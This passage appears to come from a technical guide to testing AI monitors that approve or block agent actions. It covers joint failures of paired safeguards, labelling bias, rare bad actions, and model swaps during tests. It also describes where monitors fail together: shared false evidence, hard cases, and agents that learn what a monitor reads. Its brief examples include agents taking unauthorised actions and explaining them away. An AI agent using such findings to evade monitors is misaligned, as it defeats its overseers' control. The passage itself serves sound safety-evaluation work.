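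All four monitors missed less misconduct when they had to quote evidence, but for three of them false alarms rose by more than misses fell. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to report no misconduct if the evidence was insufficient. A monitor searching for something to quote may mistake harmless text for evidence of misconduct. The longer prompt also covered the broader target of "misbehavior-driven features", so the demand for evidence may not be the only cause. Qwen3-14B had fewer misses and fewer false alarms, which is a reason to test the exact model in use.

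A restoration test should keep the instructions as similar as possible between runs. For example, the monitor can be given the same prompt both times, with the withheld field marked "not available" in the restricted run.

### The joint-failure test

If a company uses two safeguards and holds any action that either one blocks, a bad action gets through only when both miss it. Suppose one misses 10% of bad actions and the other 17%. Then 1.7% of bad actions get through if the failures are independent (0.10 × 0.17), and 10% get through if they overlap fully.

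To find out where a real pair falls between these extremes, the tester runs both safeguards on the same bad actions and uses

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

In an invented set of 100 bad payments, the first safeguard misses 10, the second misses 17, and 4 escape both. The second therefore misses 40% of the payments that the first lets through, compared with 17% overall. This suggests some overlap in their failures, but the 40% comes from only ten payments. The Wilson formula from section 2 gives an interval of 17% to 69%, so the share of bad payments that escape both could be from 1.7%, the figure for independent failures, to almost 7%. With 1,000 bad payments and the same proportions, the interval would be 31% to 50%, which rules out independence. The number of cases the first safeguard misses limits the precision of the estimate, so better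 safeguards need more labelled cases to test.

Yang measured how often monitors miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two Claude models each missed 59 of them (10.5%). If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29 (5.2%). Yang also paired one of these models with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on their own. Both the model and the rules missed only 7 actions (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the Claude models' misses about as much as the two Claude models' misses overlapped with each other, so using another developer's model brought no clear benefit.

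Seven shared misses are too few to prove that the rules and the model fail independently, and Yang reports that a planned test for this did not succeed. The rules were also weak outside the area they were written for, missing 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the set of 189, which covered cloud systems and similar topics. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced their misses on all 560 actions by about a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed. A safeguard's accuracy on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards.

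Overlap in what two monitors miss does not show that the same input misled both, because some cases may be harder for every monitor. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard. One monitor misses 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, the other misses 4% and 30%, and their failures are independent within each half. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 17%, but (0.02 × 0.04 + 0.18 × 0.30)/2 = 2.7% of bad actions escape both, compared with 1.7% if their failures were independent across all cases. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between language models, depending on how he measured it.

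A developer can test the effect of shared input more directly by giving the second monitor a different source and measuring the overlap again. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that false evidence about a payment misled monitors at the same time when they read the same record, but did not mislead those that read other records.

### Labels made from the full record

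All these tests depend on someone knowing the correct verdict. Labellers usually read the full record, so a restricted monitor's errors can be hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor misses 40 bad payments, and in 28 of them the only sign of trouble is in an email it never received. Those 28 are real failures of the system, but a more careful monitor with the same input could not have avoided them. Fixing them requires showing the monitor another field, while the other 12 call for a better model or prompt.

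Labellers can separate the two by first answering from the monitor's input alone, with "cannot tell" as an option, and then reading the rest. The order matters because once a labeller knows about the withdrawal, the approval record may seem more suspicious than it is. Forensic examiners study the latent print before seeing the suspect's for the same reason.

Showing labellers the full record can also distort their labels. If they believe the agent's explanation for an unauthorised action, they will mark the action as authorised, and a monitor that rightly blocks it will appear to be wrong. It is safer to base the label on a fact, such as an entry in the approvals system, and to hide the agent's prose and the monitors' verdicts from the labellers.

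AutoMonitor-Bench has a version of this problem. In 481 of its 1,505 cases of misconduct, a model followed a misleading hint. Yang and colleagues identified these cases by checking that the same model answered correctly when run without the hint. The monitor never sees that run, so it can't determine whether the hint caused the mistake, though it may detect that the answer is wrong and matches the hint.

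Careful labelling can also make a test too easy. For Yang's set of 189 actions, an independent annotator relabelled 224 candidate cases without seeing the original labels, and the 31 cases on which the annotator disagreed were discarded. This made the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably removed the ambiguous cases, where monitors are also most likely to make mistakes.

A tester also has to decide how to count verdicts that refer a case to a person. One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as a catch only if somebody will review the case in time.

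### Rare bad actions and changing conditions

AutoMonitor-Bench contains equal amounts of good and bad behaviour, but bad actions may be very rare in real use. If a monitor misses 10% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones, about 95% of the actions it blocks in a balanced test are bad. If only 1 action in 1,000 is bad, then among 100,000 actions it correctly blocks 90 and wrongly blocks 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the blocked actions are bad. If the cases are equally difficult, the miss and false alarm rates are the same in both settings, but the work they create for human reviewers is very different.

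Real bad actions are also hard to collect because they are rare. If 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, a company would have to label about 100,000 to find 100 bad ones. With fewer bad actions, even catching every one is weak evidence that the monitor rarely misses. A monitor that catches all of 50 bad actions could still have a miss rate of almost 6%, since a monitor that misses 6% would catch all 50 about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

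The joint-failure test is meant to find bad actions that every safeguard misses, so labelling only flagged actions would leave them all out. The company also needs to label a random sample of unflagged actions, or plant bad actions of its own, though these may differ from real ones.

The model behind a monitor can also change during a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them, and usually the only sign was a field naming the model. If the model changed between the two halves of a swap test, the effect would look like an influence of the swapped text. Testers can guard against this by recording which model gave each verdict and running the two versions in mixed order. Any of these results may also stop holding once an agent learns what the monitor reads and changes its behaviour.
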